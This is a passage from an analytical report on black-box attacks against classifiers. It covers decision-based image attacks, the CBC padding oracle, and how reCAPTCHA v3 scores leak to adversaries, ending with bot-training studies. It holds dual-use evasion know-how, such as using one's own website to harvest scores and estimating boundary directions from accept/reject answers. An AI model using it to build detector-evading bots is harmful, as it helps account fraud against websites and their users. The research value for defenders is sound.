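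If the rejected class is convex and costs add up feature by feature, as in the formula above, the adversary can again restrict the search to inputs that change a single feature. Any input that changes several features lies between inputs of the same total cost that each change only one of them. If the classifier rejects all of those single-feature inputs, it must also reject everything between them. With *D* features, the adversary has only 2*D* inputs to check at each cost, because each feature can be raised or lowered, and can find the lowest accepted cost by repeated halving. Nelson and colleagues reduce the number of queries further. When the classifier accepts an input at some cost, their method drops every direction that is still rejected at that cost. If a search along one line takes *L* halving steps, the method needs on the order of *L* + √*L* · *D* queries, and they prove that no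 method can always succeed with fewer than the larger of *D* and *L*. For spam data with 57 features and ten halving steps, their worst-case guarantee is roughly 1,000 queries, and the lower bound is 57.

The other cases are less favourable to the adversary. If the accepted class is convex, the best method Nelson and colleagues offer needs a number of queries that grows with the fifth power of *D*. This is polynomial, but with 57 features, 57⁵ is already about 600 million, before constants and logarithms. If the rejected class is convex and the adversary measures changes to an instance by straight-line distance, the number of queries can grow exponentially with *D*. With 57 features, any method needs more than 10²⁰ queries in the worst case to get within 10% of the minimum distance.

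That last figure is good news for operators only if the adversary wants a nearly minimal distance. The simple search that changes one feature at a time still finds an accepted input whose straight-line distance is within about 7.6 times the minimum. Sethi and Kantardzic note that an adversary who wants to cause any false negatives they can will not bother with near-optimal inputs. For someone who only needs a fake account, a script that waits several times longer than necessary may be good enough.

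Evading a classifier can also take fewer queries than copying it. After some queries, many different classifiers are still consistent with the answers. An adversary who wants to copy the classifier has to keep querying until those candidates agree on almost every input, which for convex classes in general takes a number of queries exponential in the number of features. To evade it, the adversary only needs to find one input that is close enough to the intended attack under all the remaining candidates, even if they disagree about everything else.

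### What the theorems assume

The results for many features rest on the strong assumptions that the adversary knows the features and can query any combination of them, that the rule doesn't change, and that every answer is true. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary may know only some of the features and may see only some of the answers, or noisy ones. A query also has to be a real email or registration, and it can be hard to write an email with exactly the features a method requires. Lowd and Meek leave open how their method would handle noise, and whether what an adversary learns about a frequently retrained spam filter would stay useful.

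However, the theorems give worst-case query counts, and an adversary with a rough idea of what normal visitors look like starts much closer to the goal. The number of queries needed may also depend on the training method. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) count the queries an adversary needs to do about as well as one with full knowledge of the model. Their bounds suggest that some learning algorithms produce classifiers that are inherently better than others at resisting adversaries with limited queries.

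The assumptions did hold in a well-known case from cryptography. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes an attack on a common way of encrypting messages in blocks of eight bytes. If a message doesn't fill its last block, the sender pads it in a fixed, publicly known format. The receiver decrypts the message and checks the padding, and in some systems sends back an error if the padding is invalid. An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted block can send the receiver altered messages built around it and note which ones have valid padding. For each byte, normally one of 256 alterations produces valid padding, and that alteration reveals the byte. This takes 128 attempts per byte on average, or about 1,024 for the whole block, although the block could hold any of 2⁶⁴ values. Each answer reveals only a sixteenth of a bit on average, but together the answers let the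 attacker read the text without learning the key.

Vaudenay also considered receivers that send no error message, and thought that the lack of further activity would ultimately leak the same bit. Some systems ended the session at the first invalid padding, which gave the attacker only one guess per session. Black and Urtubia later showed in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* that such attacks were pervasive.

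Vaudenay proposed that the receiver first check whether the message really comes from the sender, and check the padding only if it does. An attacker's altered messages then all fail the first check, so the padding no longer affects the answer. A public website can't use this fix, because the receiver of an encrypted message knows whom to expect, while the website has to classify people who have never registered with it before.

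## How repeated decisions show an adversary which way to move

When the script's author searched for the shortest pause that works, each rejection meant that the pause had to be longer, because the author already knew that longer pauses help. An adversary who has to change several features at once usually doesn't know in advance which way to move. If the website rejects a script, the reason may be the pause, the mouse speed or both, and the rejection looks the same in each case.

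A single decision doesn't show an adversary which way to move. The methods of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson and colleagues solve this by changing one feature at a time, but their guarantees hold only when the boundary is straight or the class on one side of it is convex. A neural network's boundary can have almost any shape, and since 2017 researchers have found ways to follow those boundaries too. If two nearby inputs receive different decisions, the boundary must run between them, so an adversary can work out which way it faces by comparing decisions on inputs close to it. These inputs also have about an even chance of passing, so each decision reveals close to a full bit of information.

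Nearly all tests of these methods use image classifiers. In these tests, an image that the classifier mislabels corresponds to an accepted input, and the adversary wants it to differ as little as possible from the original. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

### Walking along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack in 2017. It starts from an input that the classifier already accepts, which may be far from the one the adversary wants, and moves it towards the wanted input while keeping it accepted.

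In the two-feature example, the attacker wants the website to accept the crude script, which moves the mouse at 2,000 pixels per second and clicks after 0.05 seconds. The attack can start from an ordinary visit, with a mouse speed of 1,000 pixels per second and a click after 0.6 seconds. If 1,000 pixels per second count as much as one second, the two are 1.14 units apart. In each round, the attack takes a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the crude script the same, and then a small step towards the script. If the website accepts the result, the next round starts from there; otherwise, the attack goes back and tries another random step. With the threshold at 0.5, the attack ends near a speed of 1,913 pixels per second and a click after 0.483 seconds. This is 0.44 units from the crude script, and no accepted input is closer.

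The attack picks the directions in this walk at random, and the classifier's decisions determine which ones it keeps. The decisions also help set the length of the steps. Where the boundary is nearly straight, about half of the sideways steps stay on the accepted side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curve, and the attack shortens them.

Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on 250 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Against ResNet-50, a widely used network, its median squared change per colour value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, about as small as the 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ achieved by two attacks with full knowledge of the network. But it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per picture. DeepFool, which made the smaller changes of the two full-knowledge attacks, needed only 7 predictions and 37 calculations of the gradient, the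 direction in which the network's output changes fastest.

Most of those 1.2 million queries only made an already tiny change smaller. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only the cat, while the network still labelled the picture a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also tested two models run by Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the internet. One model recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returns confidence scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. For a few pictures, the attack found changes as small as those on ResNet-50. For most, the squared change was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², at least ten thousand times larger, and left slight noise that a viewer could sometimes notice. Brendel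 and colleagues selected the pictures themselves and give no query count for these tests, so the results show that the attack can work on a commercial service, but not how often it succeeds or how many queries it needs.

### Turning decisions into a distance

The Boundary Attack throws away much of what it learns, since a rejected step only sends it back to where it was. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way to get a number out of the decisions. They fix the wanted input *x*₀, choose a direction θ of length 1, and ask how far one has to go in that direction before the classifier accepts:

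*g*(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the classifier accepts *x*₀ + λθ

The adversary can find this distance with several queries, halving the range each time, as the script's author did to find the shortest pause. Starting from the crude script, a direction that only lengthens the pause reaches the boundary after 0.45 units. A direction with 0.8 parts waiting and 0.6 parts slowing the mouse is worse, at 0.49 units. One with 0.98 parts waiting and 0.2 parts slowing is slightly better than waiting alone, at 0.44.

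A small turn in direction usually changes the distance only a little, whereas decisions jump from one value to the other at the boundary. The adversary can therefore turn the direction slightly at random, measure the distance again, and use the difference to decide which way to turn next and how far. Each measurement takes several queries, but it shows the size of an improvement, which a single decision can't. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the distance varies smoothly with the direction, the number of such turns grows at most in proportion to the number of features.

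The paper compares its method with the Boundary Attack on 100 pictures from each of three collections. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method changed the pictures slightly less after about 52,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did after 143,000. On ImageNet its advantage was modest, with an average distance of 3.1 after 237,000 queries compared with 3.8 after 261,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the Boundary Attack did slightly better. The paper's conclusion that the method needs a third or a quarter as many queries therefore fits the results on digits better than those on photographs.

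Cheng and colleagues also attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, a model that adds up the results of many short chains of yes-or-no questions about the features. Its output changes in jumps, so even an adversary with full knowledge of the model has no gradient to follow. But the distance to its boundary still varies gradually, and the method found small changes that crossed the boundary using about 4,000 to 32,000 queries. This result may matter more for websites than the results on photographs, because companies often use such trees for data made up of lists of measurements.

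### Averaging the decisions at nearby points

Measuring a distance for every small turn is still expensive. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) presented in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimates the best direction from single decisions. It first finds a point *x* on the boundary by halving. It then sends *B* probes, each a small distance δ from *x* in a random direction *u*ᵦ of length 1, and computes

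(1/*B*) Σ ψ(*x* + δ*u*ᵦ) *u*ᵦ

where the sum runs over all *B* probes and ψ is +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection. In words, the adversary adds up the directions that led to acceptance, subtracts those that led to rejection, and divides by the number of probes.

Suppose the script's author has found the boundary point at a mouse speed of 2,000 pixels per second and a pause of 500 milliseconds, and sends six probes around it. The probes are all the same distance from that point if one pixel per second counts as much as one millisecond.

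| Probe | Change in speed (px/s) | Change in pause (ms) | Decision | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | +40 | accept | (+30, +40) |
| 2 | −40 | +30 | accept | (−40, +30) |
| 3 | 0 | +50 | accept | (0, +50) |
| 4 | +50 | 0 | reject | (−50, 0) |
| 5 | +30 | −40 | reject | (−30, +40) |
| 6 | −40 | −30 | reject | (+40, +30) |

The contributions add up to (−50, +190). Dividing by six changes the length but not the direction, which is to slow the mouse by 26 pixels per second for every 100 milliseconds of extra waiting. The direction straight across the boundary is 20 pixels per second for every 100 milliseconds, so the estimate from six yes-or-no answers is off by only about 3 degrees. This result was a little lucky, and another set of six steps could easily give an estimate that is off by 20 degrees.

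Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, explain why the average works. Each step has a part that runs along the boundary and a part that crosses it. The parts along the boundary are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel out over many probes. The parts across it add up because the adversary reverses every step that led to a rejection, which makes all the steps point towards the accepted side.

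HopSkipJump then takes a longer step in the average direction, moves back towards the wanted input until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats. Chen and colleagues compared it with the two earlier methods using 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network. The table shows their median results, converted to a typical change per colour value on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Queries per picture | Boundary Attack | Cheng and colleagues | HopSkipJump |
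|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 22 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

These attacks are untargeted. The targeted version of HopSkipJump still had to change each colour value by about 7 after 20,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 to 10,000 queries were enough for targeted changes about as small as those of leading attacks that had full knowledge of the model.

The method works on photographs, even though each estimate of the best direction is poor, because it can make many estimates. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and with that many dimensions almost every random step runs nearly parallel to the boundary. For 100 probes around a point on a flat boundary, the calculated angle between their average and the best direction is typically about 89 degrees, compared with 90 by pure chance. A step in that average direction moves only about 2% of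 its length directly across the boundary, but this is ten times the share for a single random step, and the share grows with the square root of the number of probes.

Liu and colleagues improved the estimates in their attack, qFool, by drawing the random steps only from smooth patterns, in which neighbouring pixels change together. This cuts the number of dimensions to about a ninth. With 10,000 queries per photograph on ResNet-50, the squared change was 28 times smaller than with the Boundary Attack, or 11 times smaller when qFool was not restricted to smooth patterns.

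qFool also relies on the boundary being nearly flat close to the original picture, so that a direction estimated at one point is still roughly right at the next. It therefore needs only two to four rounds of estimation, while the Boundary Attack went through about 500 in the same test. Within a round, the probes don't depend on one another's results and the adversary can send them all at once. Against an online shop that cancels suspicious orders a day later, this would be the difference between a few days and more than a year.

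Liu and colleagues tried qFool on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. Like Brendel and colleagues, they used only the top label and ignored the confidence scores. After 1,500 queries, the service labelled a picture of a dog as "hair", and after 500 queries it labelled a flag as "sky". The changes to the pictures were too small to see. However, these are only two examples, and the paper gives no success rate for the service. Liu and colleagues also accepted whichever new label the attack reached first, which is easier than getting one the adversary has chosen.

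### Query counts in 2024 and 2026

To measure how many queries an attack needs, a researcher has to specify how small the change must be. Later papers mostly set a maximum change to any colour value and count the queries until the attack gets below it.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) noticed in *ADBA* that an adversary can compare two directions without measuring the distance in either, by testing both at the same distance. If the classifier accepts one and rejects the other, the accepted direction reaches the boundary sooner. If the tested distance gives each direction an even chance of acceptance, the two decisions differ half the time. The adversary then needs an average of two attempts, or four queries. Measuring a distance precisely took about ten queries per direction.

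When untargeted, the better version of this attack succeeded on at least 99.3% of ImageNet photographs for each of six networks. It changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 levels. Depending on the network, the average number of queries ranged from 198 to 686 and the median from 115 to 273.

Comparisons between attacks in such papers need some caution. Wang and colleagues report that HopSkipJump stayed within the same limit for only 12.7% of photographs on ResNet-50, even with 10,000 queries. Chen and colleagues had found a median change of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a network of the same design, so more than half of their pictures were well within 0.05. The networks may have been trained differently, or the attack may have had different settings. Average query counts can also mislead, because they usually leave out the failures. In Wang and colleagues'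 test, the method of Cheng and colleagues averaged about 2,100 queries on ResNet-50 but succeeded on only 9.2% of the pictures.

A targeted attack must first find a direction that leads to the class the attacker wants. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an example picture of that class. On ImageNet, the direction suggested by such an example led to the wanted class in 10.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for an example of some other class. GuidedRay varies the example, tests each resulting direction with one query until one works, and then reduces the size of the change. The table shows the share of 1,000 pictures on which GuidedRay and HopSkipJump each succeeded, with a maximum change of about 8 of 255 levels for the small CIFAR pictures and 51 for ImageNet.

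| Pictures | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | GuidedRay | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | HopSkipJump | 0.4% | 1.4% | 6.5% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |

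So an attacker can now often get some wrong label with a few hundred queries, but may not get a particular wrong label even with several thousand. The contrast is sharpest for RayS, an older attack included in both papers, which succeeded on about 99% of ImageNet photographs in Wang and colleagues' untargeted test but on none in Yuan and colleagues' targeted test, even though the targeted test had a looser limit.

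A website's detector falls between these two cases. It has only two classes, so any change of label is the one the adversary wants, as in an untargeted attack. But an untargeted attack on a photograph can start from random noise, which a network readily mislabels, whereas a website's detector is unlikely to classify random noise as a person. The adversary therefore needs a real example that the website accepts, which is easy to get by registering by hand. More examples help. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries was 40.2% with one picture of the wanted class and 77.4% with 30.

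Yuan and colleagues also attacked two CIFAR-10 networks whose developers had used adversarial training, a defence that includes altered pictures with the correct labels in the training data. GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of the pictures after 5,000 queries, and none of the other attacks got above 1.3%. This is a large improvement over 81.0%, but it holds for targeted attacks that may change each colour value by no more than 8 levels, and someone writing a script has no such limit.

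### What scores add

The six probes would have been useless around the crude script, because its pause is about 50 milliseconds and the website would have rejected all of them. Each ψ in the formula would be −1, and the average would depend only on which steps the author chose. For the six steps in the table, it would point towards a slower mouse and an even shorter pause. The shorter pause is the wrong direction, and the pause matters more than the mouse speed.

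An adversary who sees scores can find the direction exactly with three queries, even though the website rejects all three scripts. The crude script scores 0.05. It scores 0.10 if its pause is 50 milliseconds longer, and 0.04 if its mouse instead moves 50 pixels per second faster. An adversary who sees only decisions needs an accepted input to start from, about ten queries to find a point on the boundary, and then six probes to approximate the direction.

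A neural network's scores also change continuously as the input changes, as Cheng and colleagues point out, whereas its decisions stay the same until the input crosses a boundary. An attacker whose every attempt has been rejected can therefore still learn from scores, so the two kinds of attack usually start on opposite sides of the boundary. In the general scheme that Zheng and colleagues use for their benchmark, a score-based attack starts from a rejected input and follows the scores towards the boundary, while a decision-based attack starts from an accepted input and works back towards it.

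The number of queries that scores save on a real network is harder to estimate. Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the same pictures and networks, but ranked them separately, and the query counts measure slightly different things. A score-based attack stops as soon as it crosses the boundary within the permitted change, whereas a decision-based attack starts across the boundary and uses its queries to reduce the change. In both groups, the best attack also used a substitute model to suggest directions. An adversary with a good substitute may therefore depend less on seeing scores than the two-feature example suggests.

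Scores can also be less useful to an attacker than decisions. In an early defence called defensive distillation, developers train a second network on the outputs of the first in a way that pushes its scores very close to 0 or 1. Small changes to a picture then barely change the scores, and the success rate of attacks that relied on those score changes fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. But the decision boundary stayed roughly as close to the pictures as before. Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack, which uses only decisions, still worked on these networks and needed changes of a similar size to those needed on undistilled ones.

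### What experiments on images leave out

In most of these experiments, the researchers ran the network on their own computers, where they could send a million queries without being blocked. Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision were live services, but they label pictures for customers and weren't protecting anything in these tests. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, the 1.2 million queries of the original Boundary Attack would take about 11 hours. A website that allows a few registrations per address would stop the attack almost immediately, unless the adversary had an unlimited supply of addresses and accounts. Chen and colleagues also note that an operator may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. All the attacks in this section produce such queries, because they try small variations around one point.

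An image attack can also set every pixel to any value, whereas a script has to produce the intended values through its behaviour. A script can easily pause for 40 milliseconds longer, but it can't change the age of its account that way, and one change in behaviour may shift a dozen features the adversary doesn't know about. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem by varying the behaviour directly. In this method, which researchers have used on reCAPTCHA, a program tries actions and repeats those that bring a reward.

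The networks in these tests also classify the same picture the same way every time, and they don't change during the attack. A small change in a live detector's rule can reverse its decisions on inputs close to the boundary, where the methods make most of their queries.

In one respect, though, the experiments make the adversary's task look harder than it is. Most of the queries go into making the change very small, but someone writing a script only to obtain an account can stop much earlier. Stopping early matters a great deal when the adversary may lose an account or an address with each rejected query.

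## What reCAPTCHA v3 computes, and who sees the result

With reCAPTCHA v3, Google computes the score and the website's owner decides what to do with it, whereas in the two-feature example one operator did both.

Google has changed the product's name and terms since it launched v3, but this division of labour remains. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, reports that the move to Google Cloud Fraud Defense on 22 April 2026 required no changes from website owners. Sheik (2026), a Google employee, announced that under new terms from 2 April 2026, website owners would be "data controllers", who decide why and how to process their visitors' personal data, and Google would process the data on their instructions.

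### From the browser to Google and back

Suppose someone fills in a registration form on a website that uses v3. Google Cloud, the division that runs the service, describes a sequence that comes down to six steps:

1. The visitor's browser loads the page and a script from Google, which starts collecting signals.
2. When the visitor submits the form, the script asks Google for a verdict, and Google sends the browser an encrypted token.
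3. The browser passes the token to the website's server.
4. The server sends the token to Google.
5. Google sends the server a score between 0.0 and 1.0, in some cases with reasons.
6. The server decides what to do with the registration.

The browser carries the token but can't read it. Google sends the score directly to the site's server, so a visitor could inspect everything the browser sends and receives without finding the score. This also prevents the visitor from altering the score on the way.

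Along with the score, the server receives the time, the website's name and the "action", a label such as "login" that the owner gives to each protected step. The owner is supposed to check that the label is the expected one, because a mismatch suggests that someone is falsifying it.

Google reveals little about how it computes the score. Google Cloud says that a group of machine-learning models calculates an "abuse score" from behavioural signals. Stanislowski, in *Assessing Flaws in CAPTCHA Security through Progress in AI*, divides the likely signals into static ones, such as cookies, IP address and browser type, which hardly change during a visit, and dynamic ones, such as mouse movements, typing and pauses, which depend on what the visitor does. This division draws on research into version 2, whose script outsiders had decoded, so it is only an informed guess about version 3.

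### Four levels or eleven

According to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, reCAPTCHA v3 scores have eleven levels from 0.0 to 1.0, but a website without a billing account receives only four of them (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9). Adding a billing account triggers an automatic security review, after which the owner can get all eleven. Stanislowski's paper also gives four levels, but Stanislowski's slides add a fifth, 0.5, which looks like a mistake.

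The coarse steps hide small improvements. In the two-feature example, the three queries that revealed the best direction scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.04. If the website reported the nearest of the four levels, all three scores would be 0.1, and the adversary would learn nothing about the direction. Stanislowski adds that Google seems to vary the score at random, although the evidence again comes from the code of version 2.

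The number of levels also limits how many thresholds differ in effect. With four levels, a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.4 or 0.6, because no visitor scores between 0.3 and 0.7. An adversary trying to find the threshold of a website that doesn't treat everyone alike therefore has only three possibilities to consider, compared with ten if there are eleven levels.

Owners with billing can also receive reason codes. Google Cloud lists five, which mean that:

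- the visitor behaved like an automated program;
- the visit came from an illegitimate environment;
- its source was sending more traffic than normal;
- the visitor used the website in an unusual way;
- the website has had too little traffic for a good assessment.

Customers on the most expensive plan get further reason codes, which Google explains only on request. A reason code could be more useful to an adversary than the score. A score of 0.1 shows that something is wrong with a script, but a code for excessive traffic also shows what to change.

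### What the owner does with the score

According to Google's developer guide, *reCAPTCHA v3*, a website owner can start with a threshold of 0.5. The owner can also run the service for a while without acting on the scores, then choose a threshold after seeing how the site's traffic is distributed.

Google often recommends three responses to scores, rather than the two that one threshold gives. Google Cloud's *Best practices for protection from automated threats* gives an example for a login page where bots try long lists of stolen passwords. If a visitor scores 0.0, the website rejects the password as wrong, even if it is correct. A visitor who scores between 0.1 and 0.5 has to enter a code sent by email or text message, and a visitor who scores above 0.5 can log in without a code. A website without billing would never use the first response, because the lowest score it receives is 0.1.

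An adversary who uses a bot to try stolen passwords can't tell the false message from a true one. But if the same bot gets the message after entering the right password for the adversary's own account, the adversary knows the message is false and can infer that the website treats the bot as suspicious.

In the announcement of v3, Liu suggests two uses of the score besides a threshold. A website's owner could combine it with information that Google doesn't have, such as a customer's past orders, or use it as a feature in the website's own model. In both cases, a visitor with a high score from Google may still be turned away, so an adversary learns less about reCAPTCHA from a rejection. This doesn't help the owner much against an adversary who only wants to get into that one website, because the adversary has to get past the combined rule, and the rejections are feedback about that rule.

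### Who learns what

The table shows what each party can find out about a visit to a website that uses v3.

| | Signals and models | Score | Threshold | Website's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Knows both | Computes it | Knows it if the owner sets it in Google's console | Knows the result of its own challenges and what the owner reports |
| Site owner | Sees neither, but may get reason codes | Receives it for every visit, in four or eleven levels | Chooses it | Chooses it |
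| Ordinary visitor | Knows only their own behaviour | Doesn't see it | Doesn't see it | Sees any visible response to their own visit |
| Adversary | Knows the bot's behaviour and can vary it | Sees it on a website they own, or if another website reveals it | Can narrow it down by trying | Can compare the visible responses to many visits |

A site owner who receives every score can still misread one. Gravity Forms' *reCAPTCHA Scores and Statuses* explains that the company's form software shows the v3 score next to each entry, but a 0 sometimes means that another spam filter had already caught the entry, so the software never requested an assessment from Google.

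### How the hidden score gets out

The most common leak is the website's response, although a rejection doesn't show whether a script scored 0.1 or 0.3.

Besides accepting or rejecting a visitor, a system can ask for more proof that the visitor is human. Google's software can respond in all three ways, according to Help Net Security, and the extra proof may now involve making hand gestures in front of a camera. For an adversary whose every attempt has been rejected, a request for more proof can be a first sign of progress. Suppose the website with the two-feature detector blocks scores below 0.2, shows an image puzzle for scores from 0.2 up to 0.5, and admits the rest. If the crude script paused for a quarter of a second, it would still fail, but it would get a puzzle instead of a block, and its author would know that longer pauses help.

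Version 3 never shows a puzzle, so a website owner who wants one has to add it. In October 2025, Google released a new kind of key that adds one automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*. The owner sets a threshold, and Google shows a puzzle to every visitor who scores below it. If the threshold is 0.5, as in Google Cloud's example, a visitor who knows the threshold and gets a puzzle learns that their score was below 0.5.

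How much a visitor can learn from the puzzle depends on the owner's settings. Google Cloud's *Install policy-based challenge keys on websites* explains that everyone gets a puzzle at a threshold of 1.0 and nobody does at 0.0. At either setting, the visitor learns nothing about the score. A newer feature, which Google released for testing in July 2026, lets the owner use other criteria as well. These include the visitor's internet address, type of browser or network, and whether the visitor is a verified AI agent, according to Google Cloud's *Configure challenge policies*. An adversary who changes the script and the internet address at the same time can't tell which change made the puzzle disappear.

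A website can also reveal the score by accident. Google's encryption protects the token in the browser, but it doesn't protect the score once the website's server has it. A developer might add the score to an error message while testing the form and forget to remove it. Any visitor who looked closely would then see the score, and an adversary could use a score-based attack even though the website's owner believed the scores were secret.

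### Scores from a website of one's own

Google sends scores to site owners, and an adversary can become one by registering a website, even one with no other visitors. The adversary then receives a score for every visit, including their own. Google Cloud provides 10,000 free assessments per organisation each month, with four score levels and no reason codes. To get finer scores, an adversary has to go through a security review. Google doesn't say why it requires the review.

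These scores come from the real service, so they are better evidence than answers from a substitute model the adversary trained alone. But a script that scores 0.7 on its author's website may not score 0.7 elsewhere. reCAPTCHA learns from the traffic on each website, and Google warns that scores on a test site, or in the first seven days on any site, may differ from later ones. A website that only its owner visits will probably always look like a test site. One of the five reason codes covers this situation, in which Google has seen too little traffic to judge well.

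Owners on the paid plans can make the differences larger by telling Google which visits turned out to be fraudulent and which were legitimate. Google uses these corrections to tune a model for that website. The assessment also depends on the action, because abuse of a login page looks different from abuse of a checkout. A script's score for registering on one website may therefore be a poor guide to its score for buying something on another.

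Suppose two websites use the two-feature detector, but the second gets more bot traffic and its rule starts from 0.2 instead of 0.4. A script with a mouse speed of 2,000 pixels per second and a pause of 0.6 seconds scores 0.6 on the first website and 0.4 on the second. With a threshold of 0.5, the second website rejects it. On both websites, though, the script's score rises by 0.1 for every tenth of a second longer it waits. The adversary can therefore learn from the first website which way to change the script, but not how much to change it to pass on the second. If the second website also gave the two features different weights, the direction learned from the first would be slightly wrong.

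An adversary can't learn another owner's threshold by testing on their own website. They might guess that the other owner kept 0.5, but Google gives owners several reasons to change it. Since 2022, it has offered a recommended threshold based on each key's past scores, and newer keys allow a separate threshold for each action. In May 2026, Google changed how it distributes scores in its software for iPhone apps and advised owners who got many false positives to adjust their thresholds. Two owners who both use 0.5 may also treat a score of exactly 0.5 differently. In Google's example for the login page, a visitor with that score has to enter a code, but a key that challenges only scores below 0.5 would let the same visitor through.

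Your own website is therefore more useful for practice than for predicting what another website will do. According to Stanislowski, the researchers in the next section trained a bot on their own website, moved to a second whose owner let them see the scores, and finally tried a third where they could see only whether it blocked them.

### Acting behind the scenes

Google advises site owners to "take action behind the scenes instead of blocking traffic" and says this protects a site better. For example, a social network could hold risky comments for a moderator or limit how many unanswered friend requests an abusive user can send. A shop could process real orders before those from bots.

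The guide for developers doesn't explain why this protects a website better. Google is more explicit about payments, where it recommends letting a suspicious purchase appear to go through and cancelling it later "to avoid tipping off the attacker". The advice also applies to "carding", in which bots test stolen card numbers by making purchases. Google tells the shop not to submit these cards for authorisation, so the purchase appears to the bot to have succeeded although nobody has checked the card.

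This advice assumes that a visible block gives the adversary useful information. Google thus accepts that hiding the score isn't enough, because the site owner's response can reveal some of what the encrypted token hides. Google may also be concerned about false positives, since holding a comment for moderation harms an honest person with a low score less than blocking their account would. A later section discusses how well these less visible responses work against an adversary who checks the result afterward.

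Google's own examples don't consistently follow its advice to act behind the scenes. In the same table as that advice, Google tells website owners to ask for a second proof of identity when someone with a low score logs in, which that person will almost certainly notice. This keeps out someone who has only a stolen password, but it also immediately reveals to them that the website flagged the login as suspicious. The keys that Google released in October 2025 go further, since they respond to every low score with a visible challenge.

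## Experiments that used reCAPTCHA's responses as feedback

Three groups of researchers have used reCAPTCHA's responses to find out what gets past it. A group at Columbia University saw which kind of puzzle Google served, and a group in Paris and Toronto saw v3's scores. A Belgian group trained bots on websites that showed the scores, then tried a website that showed only whether it had blocked the bots.

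### The puzzle as a signal

Version 2 of reCAPTCHA already calculated a confidence score for each visitor, but didn't send it to the visitor or the website. Google used the score to choose between the plain checkbox, a picture puzzle and, for the most suspicious visitors, badly distorted text. Anyone who clicked the checkbox could therefore tell roughly how much Google trusted them.

In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis visited websites with an automated browser, changed individual details of the visit and used the puzzle that came back as their signal. The method is the same as comparing the two "Sale" emails, except that the response has several levels instead of two.

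The researchers found that Google served the plain checkbox once a browser's tracking cookie was old enough, even if the browser had done nothing since receiving it. This cookie is a small file by which Google recognises a browser it has seen before. The researchers had expected Google to trust a browser with a believable history, so they programmed virtual users to run searches, watch videos and follow links, with rests in between and a daily rhythm, but this activity proved unnecessary. Logging in to a new Google account made the outcome worse. The visitor's country had no effect, nor did the screen size, even when the browser claimed to have a screen of a single pixel.

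The tests also showed that reCAPTCHA collected some signals without acting on them. The decoded script of version 2 checked for a marker that automated browsers are supposed to set, but Sivakorn and colleagues set it deliberately and still got the checkbox. Someone who had only read the code would have concluded that the marker identifies a bot to reCAPTCHA.

They concluded much the same about the mouse. Erratic movements, repeated clicks, and a click with no movement at all had no negative effect that they could see. But the feedback may have been too coarse to reveal one. Suppose that v2 served the checkbox to everyone who scored above 0.5, that an old cookie gave a visitor a score of 0.9, and that erratic movements lowered the score by 0.2. The visitor would still get the checkbox, and the experimenter would see no effect. A visitor who started at 0.6 would get a puzzle after the same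 movements. The result shows that mouse behavior didn't change the outcome for visits that Google already trusted, but it might have for visitors whom Google trusted less.

What the researchers had learned let their system pass more than 50,000 checkboxes a day from a single IP address. They also built a solver for the picture puzzles, which succeeded 70.78% of the time. It relied mainly on image recognition, but the researchers also used Google's responses to configure it, first solving puzzles by hand with deliberate mistakes to find out how many Google would tolerate.

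Sivakorn and colleagues reported all this to Google, which changed both the risk analysis and the picture puzzles.

### Learning from a reward

In 2016 the researchers decided what to change next. The later studies used reinforcement learning to leave that decision to a program, called an agent. The agent tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each attempt. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. These probabilities are more or less arbitrary at the start. After each attempt, the training algorithm adjusts them so that behaviour followed by a higher reward becomes more likely.

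Let the crude script from the two-feature example choose between a short pause of 0.05 seconds and a long one of 0.6 seconds. With the short pause it scores 0.05, and with the long one 0.6. Let *q* be the probability that it chooses the long pause, and write

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*))

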